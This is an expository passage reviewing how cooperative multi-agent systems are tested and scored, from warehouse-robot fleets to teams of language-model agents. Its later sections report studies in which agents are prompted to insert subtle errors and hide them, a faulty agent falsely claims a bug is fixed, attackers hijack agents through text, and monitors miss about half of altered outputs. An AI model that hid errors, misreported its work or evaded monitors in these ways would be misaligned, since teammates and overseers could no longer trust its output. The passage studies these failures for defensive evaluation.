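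Phan and colleagues allow test agents from any algorithm, so a test set can mix agents from several. The main drawback is training time. Their shared set took 40 training runs, and building equally large sets with three algorithms would take 120. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the total at 40 and train only three or four agents of each kind with each algorithm. For a first comparison, this smaller mixed set is probably better, because ten antagonists from one algorithm may all rely on the same trick.

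### When developers train for the test

A published test set loses value once developers start to prepare for it. The crudest way to prepare is to train with the test agents. Melting Pot forbids this, but the rule depends on researchers' honesty. The problem can also appear without cheating. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a fleet that all have a true score of 0.50, with a random error of 0.03 in each measurement. The best of the 20 will score about 0.56 on average, so a developer who publishes that version in good faith will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

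A whole field can also fit its methods to one test. Gessler and colleagues worry that this has happened with Hanabi, because so many researchers test in that game. Even if each paper follows the rules, the methods that survive are the ones that happen to suit Hanabi.

Dizdarević and colleagues make it much harder to tune an agent to the test by keeping their human proxies on their own server. Researchers register an experiment in advance, receive a key, and get one evaluation run of 1,000 games. They can train on 3,079 published human games but never see the proxies' networks or the full collection of recordings.

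A single run on somebody else's server also makes failures harder to understand, because a developer whose robots jam can't replay the scene many times with small changes, as they normally would. Somebody has to pay for the server, and everyone has to trust its owner. A practical compromise is to publish some test agents for development and hold others back for the final score. With ten cooperative agents, holding back four leaves six for development, but an average over four agents is rather noisy. The held-back agents also have to come from more than one source. If they differ from the published ones only in their random seeds, a system fitted to the published agents will probably do well with them too.

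A published antagonist that works against many fleets is a ready-made attack, which is another reason to keep antagonists secret. But an intruder can train a new one, so testing with hidden antagonists can't replace testing with an attacker trained against the system. The operator can save money by training such attackers only for the systems that do best with the shared set. With two finalists, three antagonist ratios and five starting points, this would take 30 training runs, a tenth of what fresh antagonists for every system in the 2021 study would have needed. The repeated starts are worthwhile because a single search may get stuck and make a weak fleet look safe.

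## How should the results be combined into a score?

When an operator tests two fleets with the same outsiders, each fleet usually does better on some of the tests. To choose between them, the operator has to combine each fleet's results or decide which ones matter most. How the operator does this can reverse the ranking, even when the results stay the same.

### Dividing by the number of agents under test

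When outsiders (antagonists) replace some of a fleet's original robots (protagonists), the protagonists' total falls simply because fewer of them remain. Tests with few antagonists therefore count the most in an average of totals over several tests, so Phan and colleagues divide each total by the number of protagonists.

The following figures are invented. Two fleets of 16 robots each face tests with 4, 8 and 12 antagonists. One fleet is fast but easily disrupted, and the other is slower but steadier.

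| Antagonists | Robots scored | Fast fleet: boxes per robot / total | Steady fleet: boxes per robot / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 9 / 108 | 7 / 84 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 / 40 | 6 / 48 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 / 8 | 5 / 20 |
| average | – | 5.3 / 52.0 | 6.0 / 50.7 |

The fast fleet has the higher average total, although the steady fleet delivers more per robot on average and in two of the three tests. Using the lowest total instead has the opposite fault, because the lowest total nearly always comes from the test with the most antagonists. A fleet that delivered seven boxes per robot in every test would have totals of 84, 56 and 28, so its performance would wrongly appear to collapse.

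Dividing by the number of robots works only if each robot can add to the output separately. In the aisle game, three robots compete for one box, so the plain success rate is the right measure. If the score were divided, an intact team that always succeeds would get 1/3 per robot, while a pair that always succeeds next to a newcomer would get 1/2, and losing a robot would look like an improvement.

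The hunting game has a milder form of the problem. The number of prey is half the total number of hunters, including antagonists, so two protagonists among eight hunters have four prey between them. A high score per protagonist may partly reflect the extra prey. Two systems can still be compared at the same antagonist ratio, but comparing one system's scores across ratios is less reliable.

### How copies of a test change the winner

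Suppose the scores are now comparable, and two systems have each taken one test with a cooperative partner and one with an antagonist. These figures are also invented.

| | Cooperative partner | Antagonist | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

B has the higher mean and the higher minimum. If the evaluator adds three more cooperative partners that behave almost exactly like the first, A's mean rises to (4 × 0.9 + 0.3)/5 = 0.78 and B's to (4 × 0.7 + 0.6)/5 = 0.68. A now leads on the mean, although the evaluator has learned almost nothing new about either system. Adding just one such partner would also have put A ahead, by 0.70 to 0.67. B still has the higher minimum in both cases.

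This can easily happen by accident, since agents trained from different random seeds may turn out nearly identical. If cooperative tests make up a share w of the test set, A's lead in the mean is

0.2w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.3,

which is positive when w is above 0.6. The mean is a sensible score if w matches how often the operator expects each kind of change. It is misleading if w only reflects how many test agents of each kind somebody happened to train. Phan's test set has 10 cooperative cases and 30 with antagonists, so a plain mean over all 40 would set w at 0.25. If A and B scored the same in every case of a kind, B would win by 0.63 to 0.45.

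The simplest remedy is to average the results within each kind of test, then weight the kinds by their expected frequency. Somebody still has to decide which tests are of the same kind, and this gets harder as the test set grows.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose a method that finds the weights automatically. It treats the table of results as a game between two players. One chooses a system, or a random mixture of systems, and wants a high score. The other chooses a test, or a mixture of tests, and wants a low score. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of system i on test j, and qⱼ is the weight of test j in the equilibrium, the Nash average of system i is

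Σ qⱼ · Sᵢⱼ, summed over all tests j.

If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

In the example, both systems score lower with the antagonist than with the cooperative partner, so the second player puts all the weight on the antagonist. A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.6, no matter how many copies of the cooperative test the evaluator adds. Adding copies of the antagonist test would also leave the scores unchanged, because the weight would be split among them.

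Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the same property with three players in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time, so none of them is better overall. If the data include C twice, an ordinary average ranks B first because it counts B's wins over C twice. Nash averaging gives A and B a third of the weight each and each copy of C a sixth, and the players still tie. The method does not automatically extend to games with more than two players. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), earlier extensions to such games did not guarantee that copies would have no effect.

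Nash averaging can also leave most of the evidence out of the score. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied it to eight learning agents on 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight, and four agents tied for first place. When they added the scores of a random agent and of human players, four games again received weight, but only one of them had received weight before. They had to rescale all scores to between 0 and 1 beforehand, because a skiing game with huge negative scores would otherwise have received all the weight.

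The four-robot systems compared earlier show how this could mislead an operator. Both delivered 40 per cent of their boxes with three antagonists. Nash averaging would give that test all the weight and score the systems equally, even though one of them fell to 30 per cent with well-meaning strangers that pass on the left.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The weights depend on which systems and tests are in the data, the user has no control over them, and the method is adversarial by design. A small change in the results can also make the weights jump. The guarantee about copies applies only to exact copies. If near-copies differ by measurement error, the player choosing tests will favour whichever one happened to score lowest.

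Lanctot and colleagues suggest voting instead. Each test ranks the systems, and a voting rule combines the rankings. This works even if one test counts boxes and another measures minutes. However, voting discards the size of the differences, so A's lead of 0.2 with a cooperative partner counts as much as B's lead of 0.3 with an antagonist. With one test of each kind, A and B tie, but adding three copies of the cooperative test makes A win by four votes to one. Lanctot and colleagues accept this effect deliberately, because it lets users give an important test more weight by repeating it. Some voting rules do protect against near-copies of the systems being ranked, which is useful if one developer enters ten versions of the same fleet.

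### The lowest of many noisy results

Worst-case performance, the lowest score over the cooperative and adversarial cases, is also unaffected by exact copies. But each score is estimated from a limited number of episodes, so the lowest of many estimates is likely to be low partly by bad luck.

Suppose a fleet has a true completion rate of 0.5 in all 40 cases, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. That is about what 50 episodes give if each has two robots under test that succeed or fail independently, since √(0.25/100) = 0.05. For 40 independent, normally distributed estimates, the lowest is on average 2.16 standard errors below the true value:

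0.5 − 2.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.39.

The fleet therefore appears to have a worst case of 0.39, although it has no weak case. If a customer required at least 0.45 in every case, this fleet would fail the test about 999 times in 1,000. The expected lowest score would be 0.42 with 10 cases and 0.37 with 100, so adding cases increases the error and makes every system look worse, even if the new cases reveal no new weakness. Averaging the minimum over many training runs does not help, because each run's minimum is too low.

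This bias can reverse a ranking. Another fleet might have a true rate of 0.8 in 39 cases and 0.42 in the remaining one. Its lowest estimate will nearly always come from that weak case and average about 0.42. It would usually still rank above the fleet whose true rate never falls below 0.5, because that fleet's many equally difficult cases give it many chances of an unlucky result.

An evaluator can reduce the bias in several ways:

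- Run more episodes. Four times as many halve the standard error and raise the expected minimum in the example from 0.39 to 0.45.
- Report a low percentile instead of the minimum. The fourth-lowest of the 40 estimates would average about 0.43. This is steadier, but it ignores the three lowest cases, and one of them may be a real disaster.
- Retest the worst case on fresh episodes and report only the new result. In the example, the new estimate averages 0.5, as it should. If the cases really differ, though, the evaluator may have picked the wrong one, and the result will then be too optimistic.

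Retesting several of the lowest cases is a good compromise. The original test runs 50 episodes on each of 40 cases, or 2,000 in total. Another 2,000 would allow 400 fresh episodes for each of the five lowest cases, and the lowest of the five new estimates would average 0.48. Spreading the extra 2,000 evenly over all 40 cases would raise the expected minimum only to 0.42.

The problem is worse when the lowest result comes from a single run. For changes in the environment, such as a heavier object, Li and colleagues sampled 50 runs and reported the worst one. That result reflects bad luck as well as the effect of the change.

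If the test set lacks the most damaging newcomer, the minimum score will be too high instead. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, since one depends on the number of episodes and the other on the choice of test agents.

### How far performance falls and how well it returns

Average performance over an episode doesn't show the order of events. A fleet that stops for ten minutes and then recovers completely can have the same average as one that stays slow all day. Some researchers therefore compare performance before and after a change, or follow it over time.

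Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, and a later version of the same paper by Shraga and colleagues measure the share of its former performance that a group keeps. Let U(M) be the group's return in the original environment M, and let M′ be a changed environment at a distance of at most K from M. The measure used in the experiments is

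C_K = (average of U(M′)) / U(M).

The changes affect the surroundings, such as by adding walls, but the same ratio could be used when outsiders replace some of the agents. The changes also happen during training, so the ratio partly measures how well the group relearns, and a fleet with frozen policies could not relearn.

A group that does nothing before or after the change would lose nothing, and both versions of the paper warn that an inefficient group can look resilient. Their results include a less extreme example from a game where taxis pick up passengers. One group of taxis shared their most surprising experiences with each other, and another exchanged learned signals. After the largest changes, the group with signals kept 38 per cent of its former return and the sharing group kept 35 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. But the sharing group's return before the change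 was much higher, at 221 compared with 140, so its return afterwards was still higher, at roughly 77 compared with 53.

Shraga and colleagues also define a version that divides each return by the best possible return in that environment. If a wall halves the best possible return, a group whose return also halves keeps the same score. This measure is fairer because it doesn't penalise a group for losses caused by the environment, but the best possible return is often unknown.

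Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, follow the whole course of a disruption. They tested their method in a Melting Pot game in which agents harvest apples that grow back only if some remain on the tree. In some tests, apples suddenly vanished. In others, two greedy bots joined for a while. The method has four steps:

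1. Choose several measures of the group's welfare, such as the number of apples left and how equally the agents share them. Record each over time with the disruption, P(t), and without it, R(t).
2. For each disruption, note when it starts (t₀), when performance is lowest (t₁) and when the system should have settled again (t₂). Let F be the area under P divided by the area under R from t₀ to t₁, and G the same ratio from t₁ to t₂. The score for this disruption is J = [t₀ + F(t₁ − t₀) + G(t₂ − t₁)] / t₂.
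3. If one disruption scores J₁ and the next J₂, combine them as ½(J₁ + J₂)(1 + J₂ − J₁), limited to the range from 0 to 1. Repeat until one value remains for each measure.
4. Take the harmonic mean over the measures, which penalises a low value more than an ordinary mean does. For values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.60 instead of 0.75.

Suppose a fleet normally delivers 80 boxes an hour and one robot fails after 60 minutes. Over the next 10 minutes, output falls to its lowest point and averages 60 an hour, so F = 0.75. Over the following 30 minutes it averages 72, so G = 0.9. The score is (60 + 7.5 + 27)/100 = 0.945. If the same failure happened after 10 minutes, the score would be 44.5/50 = 0.89. The formula counts the time before the failure as perfect performance, so two systems' scores are comparable only if the disruption comes at the same moment.

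Step 3 is meant to reward systems that cope better with each new disruption, but it can also give a higher score to a system that did worse. A fleet that scores 0.9 on both disruptions gets a combined score of 0.9. One that scores 0.8 and then 0.9 gets 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935, although it did worse on the first disruption and no better on the second. Whenever the first score, J₁, is above one half, lowering it slightly raises the combined score, unless the combined score is already at its limit of 1. This may help explain why the trained agents in the apple game scored higher after three mild disruptions than after two, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute to the reward for improvement.

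The final score also hides which kind of disruption a system handles well. The trained agents generally beat language-model agents when apples vanished and lost to them when bots joined. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) points out that totals are less sensitive to how a system degrades and recovers, so recording the whole curve is still worthwhile. But two fleets can have the same J even if one falls sharply and recovers well while the other barely falls and then stays slow. Reporting F and G separately avoids this.

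The separation matters because withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it are different abilities. Li and colleagues found that some systems worked reliably under constant disturbance but failed when they started from an unusual state, often because they had rarely encountered such states in training. Other systems recovered from many unusual states but failed while a disturbance continued, because small errors repeatedly led them to choose the wrong actions. Under large disturbances, the two abilities were only weakly correlated.

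In a warehouse, one fleet might keep its robots so far apart that a robot with a faulty sensor hardly disrupts the others. But if the robots do get jammed in a corner, they stay there even after an engineer removes the faulty one, because they have never practised getting out. Another fleet might clear a jam within a minute but keep jamming while the faulty robot is running. The first fleet would rank high on withstanding the fault and low on recovering from it, and the second would rank the opposite way.

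### Matching the score to the decision

An operator approving an update mainly needs to know whether old and new robots can work together. The useful score is the average performance of the mixtures of versions that will run during the changeover, weighted by how long each will be in use. The operator should also set a minimum score for every mixture. If seven mixtures run for an hour each, and six score 0.95 while the seventh jams and scores 0, the mean is 0.81 even though the warehouse stops for an hour.

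A safety limit should be based on the lowest result, measured on fresh episodes, with a margin for the remaining error. Where possible, the tests should include every placement of the changed robots and an attacker trained against the system.

An operator deciding which system to buy can apply the safety limit first and then rank the remaining systems by a weighted mean. If nine changes in ten are updates and one is a manipulated robot, system A averages 0.84 and system B 0.69, so A ranks higher. But if the unchanged robots must complete at least half their work even next to a manipulated one, A's score of 0.3 rules it out and the operator should buy B.

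Maintenance planning depends on how the fleet's performance changes over time after a fault. If the fleet still works well with a faulty robot in it, the repair can wait for the night shift. A fleet that works poorly until the faulty robot is removed, but then recovers well, needs someone on site who can remove the robot quickly.

Researchers who compare training methods usually do not know which of these decisions a reader faces. They can publish the score for every test case and the number of agents and episodes it is based on, so an operator can apply weights and limits that suit a particular warehouse.

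## Do these tests carry over to teams of language-model agents?

Software companies now build teams of language-model agents. Typically, one agent plans a program, another writes the code and a third tests it, and they coordinate by sending each other text. Such a team can lose a member or have one replaced, as a warehouse fleet can. But its agents have usually never learned together, so a test has no training team to start from.

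### What takes the place of the training team

The developer chooses a model for each agent, writes a prompt that describes its role, and decides which agents send messages to which. Scoring exactly this configuration is the closest equivalent to best-case evaluation. The models did not adjust to one another in training, but the developer has probably fitted the agents to each other by hand, revising the prompts until the team worked.

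A partial change may happen because the company that hosts the planner's model replaces it with a newer version, somebody edits the tester's prompt, the coder crashes, or an attacker takes control of one agent through text that it reads. The other agents keep their models and prompts. Unlike most warehouse robots, they can ask the changed agent a question or object to what it wrote, but they can also mistakenly believe what it wrote.

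*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI agents in institutions, points out that ordinary change control would miss a provider's new model release because nobody inside the institution changed anything. It proposes suspending the affected agent until it passes a new validation. That validation sets a new baseline for the agent's own behaviour, but would not by itself show whether the agent still works well with the others.

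Hardware faults can also change how an agent behaves, even if nobody changes its model or prompt. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a model, and its accuracy on smart-home tasks fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent. Some of the damaged agents kept writing fluent, valid commands with wrong numbers. The experiment used single agents, but a teammate would have trouble spotting such errors.

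### Making one agent faulty

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared how six existing teams cope with one faulty member. Two of the teams were linear (each agent passes its work to the next), two were flat (the agents talk back and forth as equals), and two were hierarchical (for example, a judge hears two debaters). The teams had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

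The faults came from two methods. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's prompt so that the agent still does its job but adds subtle errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages, by default a fifth of the lines in each. Neither method alerts the other agents to the faults.

Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 per cent on average, flat ones 10.5 and linear ones 23.7. Losses by task were 22.6 per cent for programming, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for comparing answers and 4.7 for translation. The paper's conclusion gives 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the hierarchical teams under the two methods, without explaining the difference. The ranking of the structures is more reliable than the exact figures because it was the same for both models and both methods.

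Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical teams' resilience to several agents doing the same sub-task, so that the agent above them sees more than one version. Suppose, for example, that three agents are each correct 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If they form a chain in which every step has to be right, the team succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. If they all answer the same question and go with the majority, the team is right about 97 per cent of the time.

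| Condition of the team | Chain of three steps | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| all three agents right 90% of the time | 72.9% | 97.2% |
| one agent right only 50% of the time | 40.5% | 90.0% |
| one agent always wrong | 0% | 81.0% |

Real teams get less protection than this, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

The experiment is better evidence for redundancy than for hierarchy. It tested only two teams of each structure, and one linear team and one flat team took only the programming test, where the losses were largest. The faulty agent's job also differed between structures. It wrote the code in the linear teams but was one of two debaters in one hierarchical team.

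A team's score also depends on which of its agents is faulty. In Camel, a two-agent programming team, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. The team scored 29.3 when the agent carrying out instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. MetaGPT, a linear team modelled on a software company, scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A test that corrupts only the engineer therefore makes MetaGPT look somewhat more resilient than it is.

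A faulty agent can also mislead the others through text, which a robot in an aisle cannot do. In one example, an agent spotted a bug and asked for a correction. The faulty agent returned the same wrong code with a comment saying the bug was fixed, and the other agent approved it. This trick worked on all six teams.

A more capable model did not make the teams safer. With rewritten prompts, the average loss rose from 11.4 per cent on GPT-3.5 to 18.2 per cent on GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to hide its errors. When AutoInject corrupted the messages instead, the losses were about the same, at 12.1 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 11.3 per cent on GPT-4o.

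Two remedies repaired most of the damage. One adds an instruction to every agent's prompt to challenge what it receives, and the other adds an inspector that reads and corrects all messages. A programming team with a linear structure scored 76.2 normally, 43.3 with a rewritten coder, and 75.0 with the rewritten coder and both remedies.

### Random errors and a stubborn colleague

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied accidental failures. Their agents discuss a question for several rounds, and each reads the latest answers of the agents linked to it. In every round, each agent gives a random answer with probability p. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

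R = (1 / F(0)) · ∫ F(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

R is the average accuracy over all error rates, as a share of the accuracy without errors. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from six rates. For a team that scores 80, 78, 72, 60, 40 and 10 per cent as the error rate p rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, R is about 0.74.

In a chess test, 30 teams of language-model agents with randomly drawn networks had to name a legal move for a piece. The teams stayed far more accurate than a single agent, and resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. Teams trained with standard methods did not show this benefit of size in Phan's 16-agent factory. The chess task suits a large team because any agent can answer the question, whereas no factory agent could do a blocked agent's tasks.

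Random errors are a mild kind of partial change because they move from agent to agent, whereas an agent with a bad update stays faulty. At p = 0.2, an agent has less than one chance in 600 of failing four rounds in a row, so the other agents will usually get a proper answer from it eventually. R also gives an error rate of 0.8 as much weight as one of 0.2, although few operators would keep running a team whose agents fail four times out of five.

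How the agents were connected and prompted affected resilience even with the number of agents and links held constant. A single revision of each agent's prompt by GPT-4o raised resilience significantly. The full method also collects cases in which an agent dropped a right answer or corrected a wrong one after hearing from its neighbours, then rewrites the prompts to teach agents when to accept what their neighbours say.

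Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taming "Zombie" Agents*, tested teams on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while deliberately interfering with one agent per round. One attack made the agent trust its earlier judgement and ignore everyone else, and the other made it give a random number with a plausible explanation. A team with fixed links and several rounds of discussion lost the most accuracy, while the paper's own method, AgentRevive, lost the least. It puts unreliable agents on standby, where they contribute only a summary of their last answer, and can bring them back later.

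The stubborn agent is an easy test on these problems. A single agent running on Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in the study, answered 70 per cent of them correctly, so an agent that refuses to change its mind would often be right. Giving a random number with a convincing explanation is closer to sabotage. The experiments used at most five agents, so they don't show how well the method works in larger groups.

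### Crashes, corrupted messages and automatic repair

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested a wider range of faults. It terminated agents at random, and it scrambled or deleted words in prompts and in the messages that agents send. The paper's own system attaches a monitor to every agent. The monitor checks whether other agents' work meets the requirements of the role and whether any agents have stopped responding. If an agent stops responding or repeatedly falls short, a separate manager replaces it with a new agent that has a revised role description.

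The table shows success rates on one of the study's four benchmarks, which tests building programs with a graphical interface. All the teams ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each figure is the mean of three runs. Challenger-and-Inspector is the pair of remedies from Huang and colleagues. EvoMAC is a team that revises itself in response to feedback.

| Team | No faults | Agents terminated | Prompts corrupted | Messages corrupted | All three |
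|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Challenger-and-Inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

MetaGPT and EvoMAC score only about two points apart without faults but about 40 apart when agents crash. As in the StarCraft experiments, similar best-case scores are a poor guide to which team to trust after a severe change. Challenger-and-Inspector repaired nearly all the damage from wrong code in the earlier study but does not help much when the coder has stopped working, a difference that a test with only one kind of fault would have missed.

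MA-Mesh's scores measure how well the team works after an automatic repair. This differs from resilience as defined here, because the faulty agent does not stay in the team. Leaving failures to engineers is more sensible for language models than for robots, since replacing an agent takes only one more call to a model, while a replacement robot has to be physically moved into place.

Repair still depends on noticing the fault. In this benchmark, the monitors identified every terminated agent, 84 per cent of agents with corrupted prompts and 82 per cent of agents with corrupted messages. When an attacker wrote misleading text, they caught 93 per cent of the agents with altered role prompts, but only 52 per cent of those with altered task prompts and 56 per cent of those with altered outputs. The success rate fell to between 52 and 64 per cent. The study also assumes that the monitors and the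 manager never fail.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

One result seems to contradict these losses. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that teams of seven language-model agents still got seven to nine out of ten school mathematics problems right, depending on the network, when six of the agents were malicious.

The six agents called "malicious" in this experiment ran on a weaker model than the seventh, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini, and often gave the right answer. Before the discussion, an average of 63 to 71 per cent of the agents were right, or four or five out of seven. If the six had always been wrong, that figure could not have exceeded 14 per cent, or one in seven.

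Each task also had only ten questions, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. With so few questions, a true success rate of 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 13 points. On a second task, judging the safety of requests, only 23 to 34 per cent of the initial answers were right, and the group's success rate ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the network.

A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to the claim. Only the one honest agent started with the right answer, and the group still chose correctly on all ten questions in every network. A classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer was correct, and the group picked the answer with the highest average confidence. This works if the operator can read the internal activations of every agent, including the compromised ones. An attacker who runs an agent on their own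 computer could report any reading they liked.

Other studies find language-model agents much more fragile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on Qwen3 models had to settle on a common decision. A single agent that tried to disrupt the group was enough to make agreement collapse. Even without a disruptor, larger groups agreed more slowly and less often, as did groups whose prompts mentioned that one might be present. The effect of this warning resembles the excess caution that Phan's factory agents learned from antagonists.

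Classical theory gives a point of comparison. When every pair of agents can communicate, N agents can be sure of agreeing despite B that behave arbitrarily if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty ones. This guarantee applies only if the other agents follow a suitable algorithm exactly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that agents guided only by a prompt can fail to agree even when the number of faulty agents is well within this limit. Zheng's teams seem to exceed the limit by a wide margin, but it has to hold for the worst possible behaviour, and a weaker model that is trying to solve the problem behaves much better than that.

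Easily checked answers probably explain some of the difference between Zheng's results and Huang's. An agent that receives a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem can work through the problem again. But programs are easy to check too, and programming suffered most in Huang's tests. One of the linear teams ran its code through a compiler, and syntax errors hardly affected the team, but logic errors got through. Checkable answers protect a team only if some agent checks them in a way that catches the error. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also finds that unreliable agents can mislead reliable ones on tasks with verifiable answers.

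Redundancy explains more, because all seven of Zheng's agents work on the whole question. One good agent is enough to find the answer, and the group only has to recognise it, whereas in MetaGPT only one agent writes the code. But redundancy isn't a complete safeguard. When Lee and colleagues terminated agents in a team that debates multiple-choice science questions, the team's accuracy fell from 66.5 to 26.8 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

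The biggest difference is probably the faulty agents, since Huang's were instructed to hide errors and Zheng's were trying to do the task correctly. One experiment could separate the causes by keeping the same saboteur throughout. The researchers could test the system with a second agent in the saboteur's role, with a tool that checks the saboteur's work, and with both, then compare the losses.

### Partners who mean well

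A competent but unfamiliar agent can also disrupt a team of language models. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each receive a map with about half the squares hidden, a different half for each agent. They must agree on every move but are not told how to communicate. Their score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that they cover. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps short, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

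Most of the models could solve these mazes alone, at least in part, even when the information was split over two maps. Nearly all did reliably worse when working with a copy of themselves. In one case, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other because one gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. Robots that learned together would have settled on one order in training. Self-play scores are usually the highest in a cross-play table, but even two copies of a language model can lack shared conventions.

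A mixed pair's score could also depend on which model wrote first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 explained its coordinate system and asked for the missing squares when it went first, but partly copied its partner's looser style when it went second. A test with strangers therefore has to include both speaking orders. Two weak models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, each did better with a copy of themselves than with each other.

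The Concordia contest widened the range of partners. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, entrants wrote the program around the language model but did not choose the model itself. The program controls what the agent remembers and how it interprets a situation. The agents faced unfamiliar scenarios in settings such as haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agents were sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. Their partners included naive altruists, stubborn characters and agents that cooperate only if others do.

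The agents did moderately well at negotiation but poorly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. An agent has to do both when a teammate starts to misbehave, because it must convince the others that something is wrong. However, the contest's characters have their own interests, so its results are weaker evidence about a team whose members all want to finish the same program.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in Melting Pot's apple-harvesting game. A greedy bot harvests throughout, and apples also vanish at random one to three times per game. People stayed resilient in all nine versions of the game, whether or not they could talk. The GPT-4 agents did much worse as the disruptions increased. Exchanging messages helped them considerably, but they still did worse than people.

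People tended to leave the last apples on a tree, which lets it regrow, while the GPT-4 agents tended to take them. The agents played from a written description of the map, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Both groups also played the nine versions in the same order, from mild to harsh, so the comparison mixes resilience with the ability to learn from earlier games. GPT-4 is an old model, and the gap may have narrowed since.

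### Replacing one model with a newer one

Model updates are probably the most common partial change in these teams, and tests of them have only recently begun to appear. *TeamTR* (2026), which presents a method for training several language models as a team, describes what can go wrong when a newer Qwen3 model replaces one Qwen2.5 agent. All the agents work from a shared conversation, so even a replacement from the same model family can substantially change what the others have to respond to.

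Some of the causes are simple differences in format. Qwen2.5 may add a default instruction to the start of a conversation that Qwen3 leaves out, and Qwen3 can mark off its reasoning in a way that is unfamiliar to the older agents. The remedy is to give all agents the same format, take 500 situations from the old team's conversations, and train the new model to respond to them roughly as the old one did. This training may also remove some of the improvement the operator wanted from the new model.

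*SAT* (2026) trains the agents of a team one after another. Its team scored 56.5 on a combined measure, and the costs it lists imply three agents with about four billion parameters each. The table shows the scores it reports after several replacements.

| Replacement | Team score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| one agent by Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9 | −4.6 |
| one agent by Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 | −1.0 |
| one agent by Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | −0.6 |
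| one agent by Gemma 3 12B | 59.7 | +3.2 |
| two agents by Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | +10.4 |

The team did slightly worse after Llama 3.1 8B replaced one of its agents, even though Llama has about twice as many parameters as that agent. The agents in this test had no assigned roles, which probably made replacing them easier than in a team where one agent plans and another writes code.

The new model also inherits the old one's records. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies a single agent that works over several sessions and has its model swapped between them. When Qwen3.5-27B took over the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, its level of checking its own work fell nearly to that of the smaller model. A weaker model generally did better with a stronger model's history than with its own. An updated model may therefore behave differently in the middle of a project than it did when tested in a fresh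 conversation.

Davidson and colleagues found a related effect within a single maze. One opening message from o3 substantially improved the result, even when a weaker model took over afterwards. When two weak models started instead, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to test the replacement of an agent's model. *LatBridge* (2026), which deals with agents that exchange internal representations instead of text, found no existing method that could serve as a direct baseline for such a replacement.

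### Building a shared test set for language models

Hardly any of this work uses both cooperative and adversarial replacements. The studies that make an agent faulty do not also test replacing it with a competent agent that is new to the team, and the studies of mixed pairs and model updates do not include an agent that tries to sabotage the task. The Concordia contest comes closest because its tests include both cooperative and uncooperative partners, but the uncooperative ones are not trying to make a shared task fail.

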